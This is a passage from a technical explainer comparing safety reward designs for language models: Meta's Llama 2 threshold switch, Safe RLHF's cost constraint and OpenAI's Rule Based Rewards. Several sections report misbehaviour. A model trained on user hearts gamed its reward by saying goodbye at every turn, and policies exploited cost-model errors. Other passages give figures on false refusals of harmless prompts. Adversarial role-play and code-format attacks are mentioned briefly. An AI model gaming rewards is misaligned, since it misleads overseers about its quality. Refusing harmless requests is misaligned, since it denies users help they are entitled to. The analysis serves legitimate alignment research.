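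For helpful responses, the jump is larger and upward. With h = 0.80, raising s from 0.14 to 0.16 lifts the selected score from 0.14 to 0.80, a gain of 3.2 on the logit scale before whitening. Raising s further doesn't change the score, so the rule gives the policy a strong incentive to get just past the threshold but no incentive to make the response any safer.

Touvron and colleagues published scores that show both effects of the rule. The scores are for responses to a request for "hilariously spicy" comedy roast jokes, written by versions of the model trained on different amounts of safety data. The last three columns show the results of applying the formulas to these scores.

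| Response | h | s | u if tagged | u if untagged | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh jokes, with a request not to take them seriously | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Harsh jokes, with a reminder to use them in good fun | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Refusal to offend, followed by mild jokes | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| Refusal, with advice on harmless humour | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 1.35 |

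The first two responses are similar but fall on different sides of the threshold, so without a tag one ranks last and the other first. With a tag, the refusal without jokes ranks narrowly first. Ranking by the sum puts the mild jokes narrowly first.

### A threshold without a target

The switch has a threshold, as a constraint does, but Meta's threshold only determines which score a single response receives, while the constraint in Safe RLHF applies to the policy's average cost. Meta's rule doesn't measure how often the policy's responses fall below the threshold or adjust when too many do.

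Suppose the policy can answer an untagged prompt in two styles. A cautious style is always safe and scores h = 0.80. A bolder style scores h = 0.95 when the response is safe, but sometimes produces an unsafe response with s = 0.05. On the logit scale, these scores are 1.39, 2.94 and −2.94. The bolder style earns the higher average reward as long as no more than about 26 per cent of its responses are unsafe. This figure assumes that the threshold catches every unsafe response. With a constraint, the developer could choose the rate of unsafe responses at which the bolder style is ruled out.

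On tagged prompts, training keeps rewarding extra safety, however safe the response already is. Under a constraint that both B and C satisfied, C would be preferred because it is more helpful. The switch therefore merges the two scores into one fixed reward. A developer who wants fewer violations or fewer refusals has to adjust the tags, the threshold or the training data by hand.

### More safety data, more refusals

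Meta used the switch only in the last part of Llama 2-Chat's training. Through the fourth of five versions, it relied on rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and then learns to imitate the highest-scoring one. Meta then applied PPO to the resulting model. It also used context distillation, in which the model writes responses under an instruction to be safe and is then trained on them without seeing the instruction. Because the instruction sometimes made good answers vague, Meta kept a new response only if the safety model scored it above the original.

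Meta trained six versions of the model to study the effect of safety data. Every version used the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, but the amount of safety data ranged from none to about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose markedly and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suggest this was because the model already had enough helpfulness data.

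This result is weak evidence about the switch, because Meta trained the six versions with its supervised fine-tuning recipe, not PPO. Meta also measured safety and helpfulness with its own reward models. In a separate comparison of two reinforcement learning checkpoints, adding adversarial prompts again improved safety scores without visibly lowering helpfulness scores, but these scores came from the same reward models.

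Average helpfulness scores can hide over-refusal, which Meta calls false refusal. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted them on two sets of harmless prompts. As safety data increased, the refusal rate on ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from 0.006 to 0.05 per cent (from one refusal to eight). The other set held 210 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, which is a kind of sweet. The rate on that set rose from 15 to 27 per cent (from about 32 refusals to 57).

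The safety model sometimes gave higher scores to these refusals. When a user asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, the version of Llama 2-Chat trained without safety data tried to answer but got it wrong, and scored 0.53 for safety. The version trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan and scored 0.92. The helpfulness model gave the attempt 0.18 and the warning 0.07, but helpfulness scores have no effect on tagged prompts, so the warning would have earned the higher reward if Meta had tagged this one.

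Meta asked people to rate the finished models' responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Llama 2-Chat broke the safety guidelines about as often as the other chat models tested, or less often. Its 34-billion-parameter version had a violation rate of 4.45 per cent, close to the 3.88 per cent of Falcon, an open model whose answers were often only a sentence or two long. Llama 2-Chat's average rating was much higher than Falcon's because raters also considered helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues caution that the content standards probably favoured their own models. They also acknowledge that their safety tuning sometimes makes the models decline harmless requests or add too many safety details.

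### Meta's later reward models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different general method. Meta trained one reward model "covering different capabilities" and dropped the margin, whose benefit had shrunk as the data grew. It used the reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 responses for supervised fine-tuning. For the final step, it replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computing power and gave better results, especially on following instructions. DPO doesn't assign a reward to each new response, so there are no scores to switch between. The balance between helpfulness and safety depends instead on the preference pairs and the rest of the training data.

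Meta used separate reward models again in a project on learning from users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and used three reward models. One scored helpfulness and another scored safety, both based on comparisons by expert annotators. The third predicted whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart, which happened with about 0.1 per cent of messages. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

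Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so these weights balanced three training tasks rather than adding up three scores for the same response. This resembles the tag in Llama 2-Chat's rule, without the threshold. If the keyless-entry prompt were in the safety set, the bare refusal would win, as before, but if it were in the helpfulness set, the full harmful answer would win because no safety score would apply to it. The policy has to learn to avoid such answers from the safety prompts.

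Han and colleagues found that the heart score tended to rise with helpfulness and fall with safety. Justified refusals sometimes received lower scores because users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract this bias.

In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent. The average helpfulness score fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively, and the safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. Han and colleagues say the 28 per cent gain maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with these losses. Safety's weight was always 0.3, but its share of the total weight fell from 30 per cent to 27 and then 23 per cent as the weight on hearts grew,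 so keeping a weight fixed doesn't keep safety at a fixed level.

The version with the highest weight on hearts also learned to exploit the reward. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of the model's responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying different weights. They suggest that future work replace the linear mixture with a constraint, so that the model would be optimized for hearts only where the helpfulness score is high.

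## BeaverTails and Safe RLHF (2023): safety as a limit on average cost

A team at Peking University trained chat models under a safety constraint in 2023, two years before Han and colleagues proposed one as future work. The team described this work in two papers. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released the labelled data and ran a first experiment with it. Dai and colleagues set out the full algorithm, Safe RLHF, and used it for three rounds of training. Both papers start from Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model to follow instructions. About half of its responses to the team's test prompts were harmful, so annotators had both safe and unsafe answers to compare.

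### Safety labels first, rankings second

Ji and colleagues took their prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and a Chinese collection of safety prompts, keeping only the first question of each conversation. Alpaca-7B wrote several varied responses to each question. About 70 annotators then worked in two stages.

In the first stage, an annotator read a question and its answer together and checked them against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. The pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A harmful question could still belong to a safe pair, because a good answer can remove the risk. An answer that simply agreed with a user's antisemitic claim, however, was unsafe because it didn't rebut the claim. Factual errors mattered only if they concerned safety, law or morality.

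In the second stage, annotators saw these safety labels and ranked the responses to a prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. For harmlessness, every safe response had to rank above every unsafe one. When two responses were similarly safe, the guidelines favoured advice, objective facts or an explanation of the law over a bare refusal. For helpfulness, the aim was "to get the job done" and annotators had to ignore law and morality, so a detailed, workable crime plan counted as more helpful than a vague one.

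At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single step, and the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. The annotators and researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer could be harmless and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The team then split the task and asked about each category separately, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 per cent.

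Ji and colleagues released the data in two sizes:

| | BeaverTails-30k | BeaverTails-330k |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 7,774 | 16,851 |
| Different question-answer pairs | 30,207 | 99,734 |
| Safety labels | 30,207 | 333,963 |
| Share labelled safe | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Comparisons for each criterion | 30,144 | 361,903 |

The larger set has more than three times as many labels as question-answer pairs because several annotators judged each pair. They agreed on the safety label in 82 per cent of cases, but on the more helpful response in only 62 per cent and on the more harmless one in 61 per cent. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent agreement on each. The higher agreement on safety labels is useful for a method that depends on the border between safe and unsafe responses.

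### A cost model with a meaningful zero

A model trained only on rankings has an arbitrary zero point. This doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the responses to a prompt, because shifting the scores changes them all by the same amount. But it can change whether a policy meets a limit. A policy with an average cost of −2 meets a limit of zero, but adding ten to every cost would raise its average to 8, above the limit. Scores from rankings also aren't comparable between prompts, so an average over many prompts would mean little.

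Dai and colleagues fixed the zero by training the cost model on the rankings and the safety labels together. Let y₁ be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and y₂ the other one. Let k be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(k₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(k₂ · c(x, y₂))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the more harmful response taking the place of the preferred one. The other two terms are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative costs.

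Suppose the cost model gives an unsafe answer a cost of 3 and a safe refusal a cost of −2. The ranking term is 0.01 and the two sign terms are 0.05 and 0.13, for a total loss of about 0.18. If both costs rise by ten, the ranking term stays the same, but the refusal's cost becomes 8 and its sign term rises to about 8. Training therefore penalises this shift, which it would not do with the ranking term alone.

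Dai and colleagues show that the sign terms are also Bradley-Terry comparisons. For each prompt, imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. The model's probability that a response y is more harmful than y₀ is then:

P(y more harmful than y₀) = σ(c(x, y) − c(x, y₀)) = σ(c(x, y))

For an unsafe response, training raises σ(c), the probability that it is more harmful than the borderline response y₀, and for a safe response, training raises σ(−c), the probability that y₀ is more harmful. Both cases can be written as σ(k · c), the expression in the sign terms. Each safety label therefore adds a comparison with y₀, which nobody has to write.

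Every prompt has a borderline response with a cost of zero, so the sign of a cost means the same thing across prompts. The labels also give the size of a cost some meaning. Under the sign terms alone, a cost of 3 corresponds to a 95 per cent probability that the response is unsafe, and a cost of −3 corresponds to 5 per cent. The ranking term complicates this reading because it also separates responses on the same side of zero, for example by raising the cost of the worse of two clearly unsafe responses.

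The ranking term and the sign terms are compatible only if the labels and rankings are consistent. If an annotator ranked a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one, the ranking term would push the safe response's cost above the unsafe one's, while the sign terms would push it below. The rule that safe responses rank above unsafe ones prevents this conflict.

To test the design, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on harmlessness rankings alone, using data from their first round. It predicted the annotators' preferences 69.5 per cent of the time but the safety labels only 55.4 per cent of the time, which is little better than guessing, since about 51 per cent of the responses in that round's pairs were unsafe. The combined model reached 74.5 and 95.6 per cent. The gap arose partly because only 15 per cent of the pairs compared a safe response with an unsafe one, so most rankings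 held no information about where the boundary between the two lay. Both responses were safe in 41 per cent of the pairs and both were unsafe in 44 per cent.

### From every response to the average

With a meaningful zero, the most direct way to require safety is to apply the limit to every response:

maximise: average of h, subject to: c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

A language model usually gives some probability, however small, to almost any sequence of words. Taken literally, the condition would therefore fail for nearly every policy. The averaged version that Dai and colleagues used instead also has an adjustable offset d:

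maximise: average of h, subject to: average of c + d ≤ 0

The average cost can therefore be no higher than −d, which is zero when d = 0 and −3 when d = 3. Dai and colleagues introduced d to control how likely the policy is to produce harmful responses.

That control is indirect because the limit applies to the average cost rather than the rate of harmful responses. If 90 per cent of a policy's responses have a cost of −5 and 10 per cent have a cost of 10, the average is −3.5, which meets the stricter limit of −3 even though one response in ten is unsafe. A policy whose responses all have a cost of −2 fails the same limit, although all of them are safe.

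Costs can also offset one another between prompts. Suppose a quarter of the training prompts are ordinary questions whose answers each have a cost of −6, and the rest are risky questions whose answers each have a cost of 2. The average is zero, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though it answers every risky question unsafely. The strictness of a limit therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts, and adding harmless ones can loosen it. In the first round of Safe RLHF, 27 per cent of the prompts had nothing to do with safety.

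### Updating the policy and the multiplier

With the offset included, the Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constrained problem into this one:

minimise over policies, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −(average of h) + λ · (average of c + d)

If a policy violates the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ raises the expression without bound. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 maximises the expression and leaves only the helpfulness term. The policy that minimises this maximum is therefore the most helpful one that meets the limit.

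Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, so training alternates between the policy and λ. For each response in a batch, PPO estimates two advantages, which measure how far the helpfulness score and the cost are above or below what training expected. It then updates the policy on the combination:

(helpfulness advantage − λ · cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing as λ rises. Helpfulness and cost each have half the weight when λ = 1, and cost has 80 per cent of the weight when λ = 4.

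The KL penalty lowers the helpfulness reward and raises the cost. In the conference version of the paper, the reward and the cost each include the full penalty, with a coefficient β of 0.1, so after the division by 1 + λ the combined penalty is still β, whatever the value of λ. In their earlier preprint, Dai and colleagues put half the penalty in each, which makes the combined penalty β/2. Both versions list the same β and report the same results, so it isn't clear which penalty the team used.

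After the policy update, λ changes according to this rule:

new ln λ = old ln λ + α · λ · (average of c + d)

Here α sets the speed, and training estimates the average cost with a moving average over recent batches. The logarithm keeps λ above zero.

Because λ also appears on the right-hand side, it changes faster when it is larger. In the first round, α was 0.01. If the average cost is 2 points over the limit, λ grows by 2 per cent per step when it is 1, by about 8 per cent when it is 4 and by only 0.2 per cent when it is 0.1. A steady excess of 2 points would take λ from 1 to 4 in about 40 steps, but from 0.1 back to 1 in about 450, which is longer than the roughly 300 steps in the published training curve for the first round. A long safe period can therefore leave λ too small to rise quickly if harmful responses return, although the higher α of 0.04 in later rounds shortens the delay.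 *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues) reports that methods that alternate in this way require a lot of computation and are often unstable.

### The keyless-entry prompt under a limit

To apply a constraint to the running example, let the border between safe and unsafe be s = 0.5, so c = 0.5 − s.

| Response | h | c |
|---|---|---|
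| A: full harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B: bare refusal | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| C: safe partial answer | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| D: borderline answer | 0.80 | 0.10 |

If the limit applies to every response, only B and C are allowed, and C wins with a helpfulness of 0.60. If it applies to the average, the policy can do better by mixing responses. It gives D 75 per cent of the time and C 25 per cent:

average cost = 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × (−0.30) = 0

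average helpfulness = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75

No other mixture within the limit is as helpful. Combining A and C, for instance, allows A 40 per cent of the time and gives an average helpfulness of 0.72. The best policy therefore meets the safety constraint exactly, even though three quarters of its responses are unsafe. This is possible because C's cost is well below zero, which offsets the cost of the more helpful but unsafe D in the average.

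The multiplier leads training towards this mixture. At any moment, the policy update favours the response with the highest h − λ · c:

| Value of λ | Favoured response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | A: full harmful answer |
| 0.29 to 0.50 | D: borderline answer |
| 0.50 to 3.33 | C: safe partial answer |
| Above 3.33 | B: bare refusal |

Suppose λ starts at 1, as it did in the first round of Safe RLHF. Training favours C, which brings the average cost down towards −0.30. Once the average is below the limit of zero, λ falls. When λ drops below 0.50, D has the higher combined score, and the average cost rises as D becomes more common. When the average passes zero, λ rises again. In the ideal case, λ settles at 0.50, where C and D score the same, and the policy settles on the 75-25 mixture. In practice, both may keep oscillating around these values.

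The offset d can remove the unsafe responses:

| d | Limit on average cost | Best policy | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | D 75%, C 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | D 25%, C 75% | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | C 100% | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | B 67%, C 33% | 0.27 |

With d = 0.3, the average limit leads to the same policy as a limit on every response. Raising the offset only slightly, to 0.4, forces the policy to refuse outright two thirds of the time. Above 0.45, no policy can meet the limit, so λ keeps rising and training favours only the bare refusal.

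The right offset is easy to find here because C has a known cost of −0.30. A real training run has thousands of prompts, each with its own range of possible answers, but the same d applies to all of them. A value of d that excludes unsafe answers on one prompt may be too weak for another and cause needless refusals on a third.

This example gives the four responses fixed scores, with the bare refusal as the safest. A cost model trained on the team's rankings might score them differently, because annotators had to prefer an answer with advice or an explanation over a bare refusal when both were similarly safe. If the cost model learned this preference, it could give C a lower cost than B, and a high λ would then favour C. The labelling guidelines can therefore discourage bare refusals, which the constraint alone doesn't do.

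### The first experiment

Ji and colleagues tried the method on BeaverTails-30k, with a tenth of the data held out for testing. The reward model picked the more helpful response 78.1 per cent of the time. The cost model picked the more harmful response 74.4 per cent of the time and matched the safety label 95.6 per cent of the time. Helpfulness scores were not significantly correlated with the safety labels, which suggests that the annotators had judged the two criteria separately, as instructed.

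They then trained Alpaca-7B using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a limit of zero, without an offset. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 85.6 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 82.6 per cent for harmlessness.

These results depend on how the model chooses its words. Ji and colleagues list failures at a sampling temperature of 1.0, where the model often picks less likely words. In one, the model explained how a mafia boss could use intimidation to protect his reputation. Lowering the temperature to 0.001, which makes the model pick the likeliest word almost every time, significantly improved its safety. Training had therefore made harmful answers less likely, but random sampling could still produce them.

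### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the cycle three times, producing the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, they chose prompts, had the latest model answer them, collected new labels and rankings, trained a new reward model and cost model, and trained the policy. The first round's reward and cost models had almost the same test accuracies as those in *BeaverTails*.

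| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| New adversarial prompts among them | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with both responses unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Limit on average cost (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Reward model, accuracy on rankings | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Cost model, accuracy on rankings | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
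| Cost model, accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

As the policy became safer, most of the original harmful prompts stopped producing harmful answers, so from the second round researchers attacked the latest model themselves and added the prompts that worked. Some attacks asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others hid the harmful request in a format, such as a Python program that judges officials by race. Beaver-v1 also gave partial refusals. When researchers asked about murder weapons, it declined to answer but then discussed which weapons a killer might choose. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage in raising helpfulness and harmlessness together.

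Partial refusals may partly explain why the cost model became less accurate on safety labels after the first round, because an answer that refuses and then helps is hard to classify. Only about 11 per cent of the responses in the third round's pairs were unsafe, so on test data with the same mix, a model that labelled every response safe would be right about 89 per cent of the time, more often than the cost model. The cost model can still be more useful, because it detects some unsafe responses and ranks them by harm. But a cost of zero had become a less reliable boundary between safe and unsafe responses just as the policy was getting close to the team's safety target. The move from d = 0 to d = 3 provided some margin for such errors.

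GPT-4 and human evaluators compared the finished models by choosing between pairs of responses, and the team converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A larger Elo lead means a higher expected chance of winning a comparison. The table gives Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B and the expected win rate for that lead on the usual Elo scale.

| Judge | Helpfulness lead | Win rate | Harmlessness lead | Win rate |
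|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 245 | 80% | 268 | 82% |
| Human evaluators | 364 | 89% | 238 | 80% |

Crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The share of harmful responses fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 per cent for Beaver-v3.

The order of the gains fits the way λ is supposed to work. In the first two rounds, the responses moved mainly towards lower cost. In the third, they moved towards higher helpfulness while most remained safe. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier, since making a policy safer has little benefit once it already meets its limit. But every round also brought new prompts, new labels and new scoring models, so the progress from Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3 can't be credited to the constraint alone. The team's comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the constraint's effect.

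The constraint did not prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the reward and cost models. Dai and colleagues used a small human evaluation and separate scoring models to compare versions saved at different points in training, and chose one that had learned enough without over-optimising. They did the same for the methods they compared with Safe RLHF. A policy can meet a limit on measured cost by producing harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, so someone still has to check the responses.

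### A small model and a home-made test

These results come from a model with 7 billion parameters that was already dated when the work appeared, and Dai and colleagues expected a newer base model to do better. They also trained only on single questions and answers, so a user who approaches a harmful subject gradually over several turns could get harmful answers from a policy that handles each question well when it is asked alone.

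The team built its own evaluation set because it found no existing one that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. The set combines prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the adversarial prompts from each round. The test therefore covers similar kinds of harm to the training data, so the 2.45 per cent figure may not hold for other kinds of attack. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that some of the 14 categories overlap or have few examples.

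Dai and colleagues don't report how often the Beaver models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which Meta had measured for Llama 2-Chat. In one of their examples, Beaver-v2 answered a request to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, while Beaver-v3 refused. They present the refusal as an improvement, but a student preparing for a debate could have a harmless reason to ask. Helpfulness gains on a set with many harmful prompts don't rule out over-refusal elsewhere, because they can come from better explanations and advice.

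The method was also expensive for a model of this size. Annotation cost about 70,000 US dollars and training equipment about 120,000. Most of the time went into defining and measuring safety rather than optimising under the constraint, since each round needed roughly three weeks of labelling and quality control, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training.

### Later data and models

The original safety labels don't record how serious a harm is, so an insult and a plan for a terrorist attack both receive k = +1. Rankings add some information about severity, but they only compare responses to the same prompt, so nothing directly trains the cost model to give the attack plan a higher cost than an insult written in reply to a different prompt. This matters because a limit on average cost treats responses with equal costs as interchangeable.

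*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset, labels severity directly and expands the 14 harm categories to 19. Minor harm has short-term effects that a person can recover from without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires government or professional intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups, lasts a long time and requires a national or international response. A cost model whose training loss used these levels could assign higher costs to more severe harms across different prompts.

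Later work builds on both the data and the algorithm. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the safety of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, as the same kind of min-max problem. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses Alpaca-7B and 10,000 samples from the Safe RLHF data for its safety experiments, so some recent evidence on these methods still comes from a model released in 2023.

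## Rule Based Rewards (2024): fitting a safety term to the helpfulness score

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards add a safety term to a helpfulness score, as Sparrow's training reward did, but Mu and colleagues fitted the term's weights to data, looking for weights that make the total reward rank sample responses in the order set by their written rules. They had a language model check responses against the rules, whereas DeepMind collected human labels for Sparrow's rules. If the written rules call for refusing the keyless-entry prompt, the method ranks the bare refusal first and the safe partial answer second.

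OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, says the company has used it since the launch of GPT-4, including to train GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the early version. GPT-4 read each response and a multiple-choice rubric, then picked the option that fitted, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. One rubric had 18 options. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, but that figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety training, including the rubrics.

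### From written policies to yes/no questions

The word "policy" has a second meaning here. A content policy is a document that sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy is a document that gives the right type of response for each category. For their experiments, Mu and colleagues wrote a simplified content policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It includes categories for acceptable requests on the same subjects, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising a historical event, so that the model can learn where refusals should stop. The behaviour policy has three types of response:

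| Response type | Example of a request | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Write a malware program | A brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added |
| Soft refusal | Give methods of self-harm | An apology that acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, without giving any methods |
| Comply | Label a text as hateful or not | A full answer |

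A moderation model assigned one of these types to each of the 5,871 training prompts. Its labels matched human labels on 85 per cent of the prompts it marked "comply", 90 per cent of those it marked for a hard refusal and 96 per cent of those it marked for a soft one. Each type has its own rules, so if the moderation model marks a harmless request for a hard refusal, training rewards the policy for refusing it.

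Mu and colleagues then broke the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" and "provides a complete and accurate response". They had found that language models judged narrow statements like these more accurately than they rated a response against a long set of instructions. A language model called the grader reads a proposition with a few worked examples and answers yes or no. The reward uses the probability it gives to "yes".

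The grader was a model fine-tuned only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content more precisely. To reduce its mistakes, the researchers labelled 518 responses themselves and rewrote its prompts by hand. The largest grader averaged 93.6 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 99.6 per cent at detecting threats and lowest, at 82.9 per cent, at deciding whether a response fully complied with the request.

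Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested whether a safety judge's probability that a response is harmless works better as a reward than the same probability rounded to 0 or 1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a commercial judge to score responses to harmful prompts. GRPO compares responses within a group, so it learns nothing from a group in which all eight get the same score. This happened in 92 per cent of groups with the rounded reward and 70–75 per cent with the probability. With the rounded reward, the share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently rated safe by the judge also rose, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. OpenAI used PPO, which doesn't compare responses within a group, so its method may gain less from using the probability.

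### Classes and the safety term

The propositions combine into five classes. The last column gives scores that Mu and colleagues set by hand to compare with their fitted weights.

| Class | Meaning | Hand-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The right behaviour, with no disallowed content | 1 |
| Minimum acceptable style | The right behaviour, with flaws of style | 1/3 |
| Unacceptable | The wrong behaviour, but logical and without disallowed content | −1/3 |
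| Illogical | A reply that doesn't follow from the conversation | −1/3 |
| Disallowed | Disallowed content somewhere in the response | −1 |

The method estimates the probability of a class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then scales the results for the five classes to add up to one. The same response can belong to different classes for different prompts. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is ideal for a request to write malware but unacceptable for a question about stealing a base in baseball. The model trained on human safety data refused to answer the baseball question.

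The class probabilities and the proposition probabilities become the features φ₁ to φ_N of a linear function, which OpenAI adds to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = h(x, y) + w₁·φ₁(x, y) + … + w_N·φ_N(x, y)

The function has 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for prompts the model should comply with. It has far fewer weights to learn than a reward model with billions of parameters, and a laptop can fit it in a couple of minutes.

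### Fitting the weights

The fit requires responses whose correct ranking is known in advance, so Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each prompt. When the prompt called for a hard refusal, the model wrote an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and an answer with the disallowed content. The team used automated checks to test whether each response had the intended features and resampled any that didn't. They also used the ideal responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

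For every pair of responses that the rules rank in order, the fit minimises a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − (R(better) − R(worse)))

Here R is the total reward. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores the disallowed answer 5 points above the ideal refusal on some prompt. The safety term is k times a class score, which is +1 for the refusal and −1 for the answer. The refusal then leads by 2k points on safety and trails by 5 on helpfulness, for a total lead of 2k − 5.

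| Multiplier k | Refusal's lead on safety | Refusal's total lead | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

With unit weights, the harmful answer still scores 3 points higher than the refusal, so training would favour it. The multiplier has to reach 3 for the refusal to outscore it by the required margin. Raising it further doesn't lower the loss, whereas a Bradley-Terry loss would keep falling as the gap widened. Mu and colleagues also applied weight decay, which penalises large weights, at the highest setting that didn't increase errors on held-out data. OpenAI says the aim is for the safety term to affect the total no more than necessary, so the helpfulness model still determines matters such as writing style.

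An oversized safety term magnifies small differences in the grader's probabilities. If the grader moves a tenth of its probability from "ideal" to "unacceptable", the reward falls by 0.4 points with a multiplier of 3, but by 1.3 points with a multiplier of 10. The larger drop could outweigh a real difference in helpfulness between two good answers.

The fit can also correct a reward model that is too cautious. Suppose the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above a good answer on a harmless prompt, and the class scores are −1/3 for the refusal and 1 for the good answer. Multiplying the class scores by 2.25 gives the good answer its one-point lead. Since h is part of the loss, a developer who changes the reward model can refit the safety weights to match the new model's scale and biases.

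The combined score is still a weighted sum, so enough helpfulness can outweigh the safety term. With class scores between −1 and 1 and a multiplier of 3, two responses can differ by at most 6 points on safety, so a disallowed answer that leads by 7 points on helpfulness would get the higher combined score. The fit rules this out for the responses in its own data, but reinforcement learning can find responses with higher helpfulness scores than any of those. The weights are fitted before training, so they don't rise when that happens, unlike λ in Safe RLHF.

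A team can check the total reward before training by counting how often it ranks a flawed response above the ideal one. The helpfulness model alone gave ideal refusals, faulty refusals and disallowed answers similar ranges of scores. With the safety term and the largest grader, the rate of these ranking errors was 0.3 per cent for hard refusals, 0.5 per cent for soft refusals and 1.5 per cent for prompts that called for compliance. About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

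### The keyless-entry prompt under a hard-refusal rule

Suppose the content policy treats the keyless-entry question as a request for criminal advice, which calls for a hard refusal. The bare refusal is ideal, and the safe partial answer counts as unacceptable because it isn't a refusal, even though it contains nothing disallowed. With the hand-set class scores and a grader that is certain of each class, the smallest multiplier that gives every required margin is 1.95.

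| Response | Class | h | Safety term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full harmful answer | Disallowed | 0.90 | −1.95 | −1.05 |
| B: bare refusal | Ideal | 0.10 | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| C: safe partial answer | Unacceptable | 0.60 | −0.65 | −0.05 |
| D: borderline answer | Disallowed | 0.80 | −1.95 | −1.15 |

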